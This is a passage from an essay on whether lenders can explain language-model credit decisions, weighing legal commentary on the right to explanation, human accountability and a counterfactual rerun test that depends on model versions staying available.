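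Tests find only the influences that somebody thinks to test for, and good average results don't help someone whose letter the model misread. A refused applicant can't observe whether she would have repaid the loan, whereas a patient can usually tell when a drug isn't working. A table of error rates also wouldn't satisfy her right to an explanation under the GDPR.

A second objection is that people can't fully explain their decisions either. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), an article from the law firm Debevoise, asks whether a loan officer knows how much her view of the economy or her doubts about an applicant's side job affected her decision. It distinguishes a full account of the inner workings behind a decision, which neither people nor language models can give, from the main reasons for it, which US credit law requires. It argues that language models can already meet the standard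 of explanation we expect of people for most decisions.

The comparison with people is fair, but Debevoise's example of a tool that scores job applications assumes that the tool can identify the two factors that weighed most. Debevoise concedes in the same article that a language model's answer about its own reasons "almost certainly won't be accurate". The two factors would therefore have to be identified some other way, and none of the four kinds of explanation can do that reliably yet.

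Society doesn't simply trust human decision-makers either. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* points out that human failings are a reason to set standards for judging important decisions. A loan officer has to follow a policy, her manager can question her, and a court can call her as a witness. Her explanation of a decision may be mistaken, but she can be held responsible for it. If a language model gives the explanation, only the lender and the developer can be held responsible.

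Mondaq argues that the laws don't require a perfect reconstruction, and that a firm can always explain some things about an opaque system. These include the data and policies it used, the model version, how it validated the system and whether a person can review the result. All of this is worth telling an applicant, but it mostly describes the system, so she still wouldn't know whether the sentence about her job helped or harmed her.

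A lender can test whether a sentence in an applicant's letter affected a model's decision by running the model 1,000 times with the sentence and 1,000 times without it, then reporting how the refusal rate changed. A loan officer can't be tested this way, because he can't forget the first letter and judge a second version afresh. An auditor can repeat the test if the lender has kept the full prompt, the retrieved documents and the settings, and if the same model version is still available. Many lenders would rent the model from a developer, and developers regularly retire old versions. Unless the contract guarantees access for as long as an applicant can bring a claim, the test may no longer be possible by the time she disputes the refusal.
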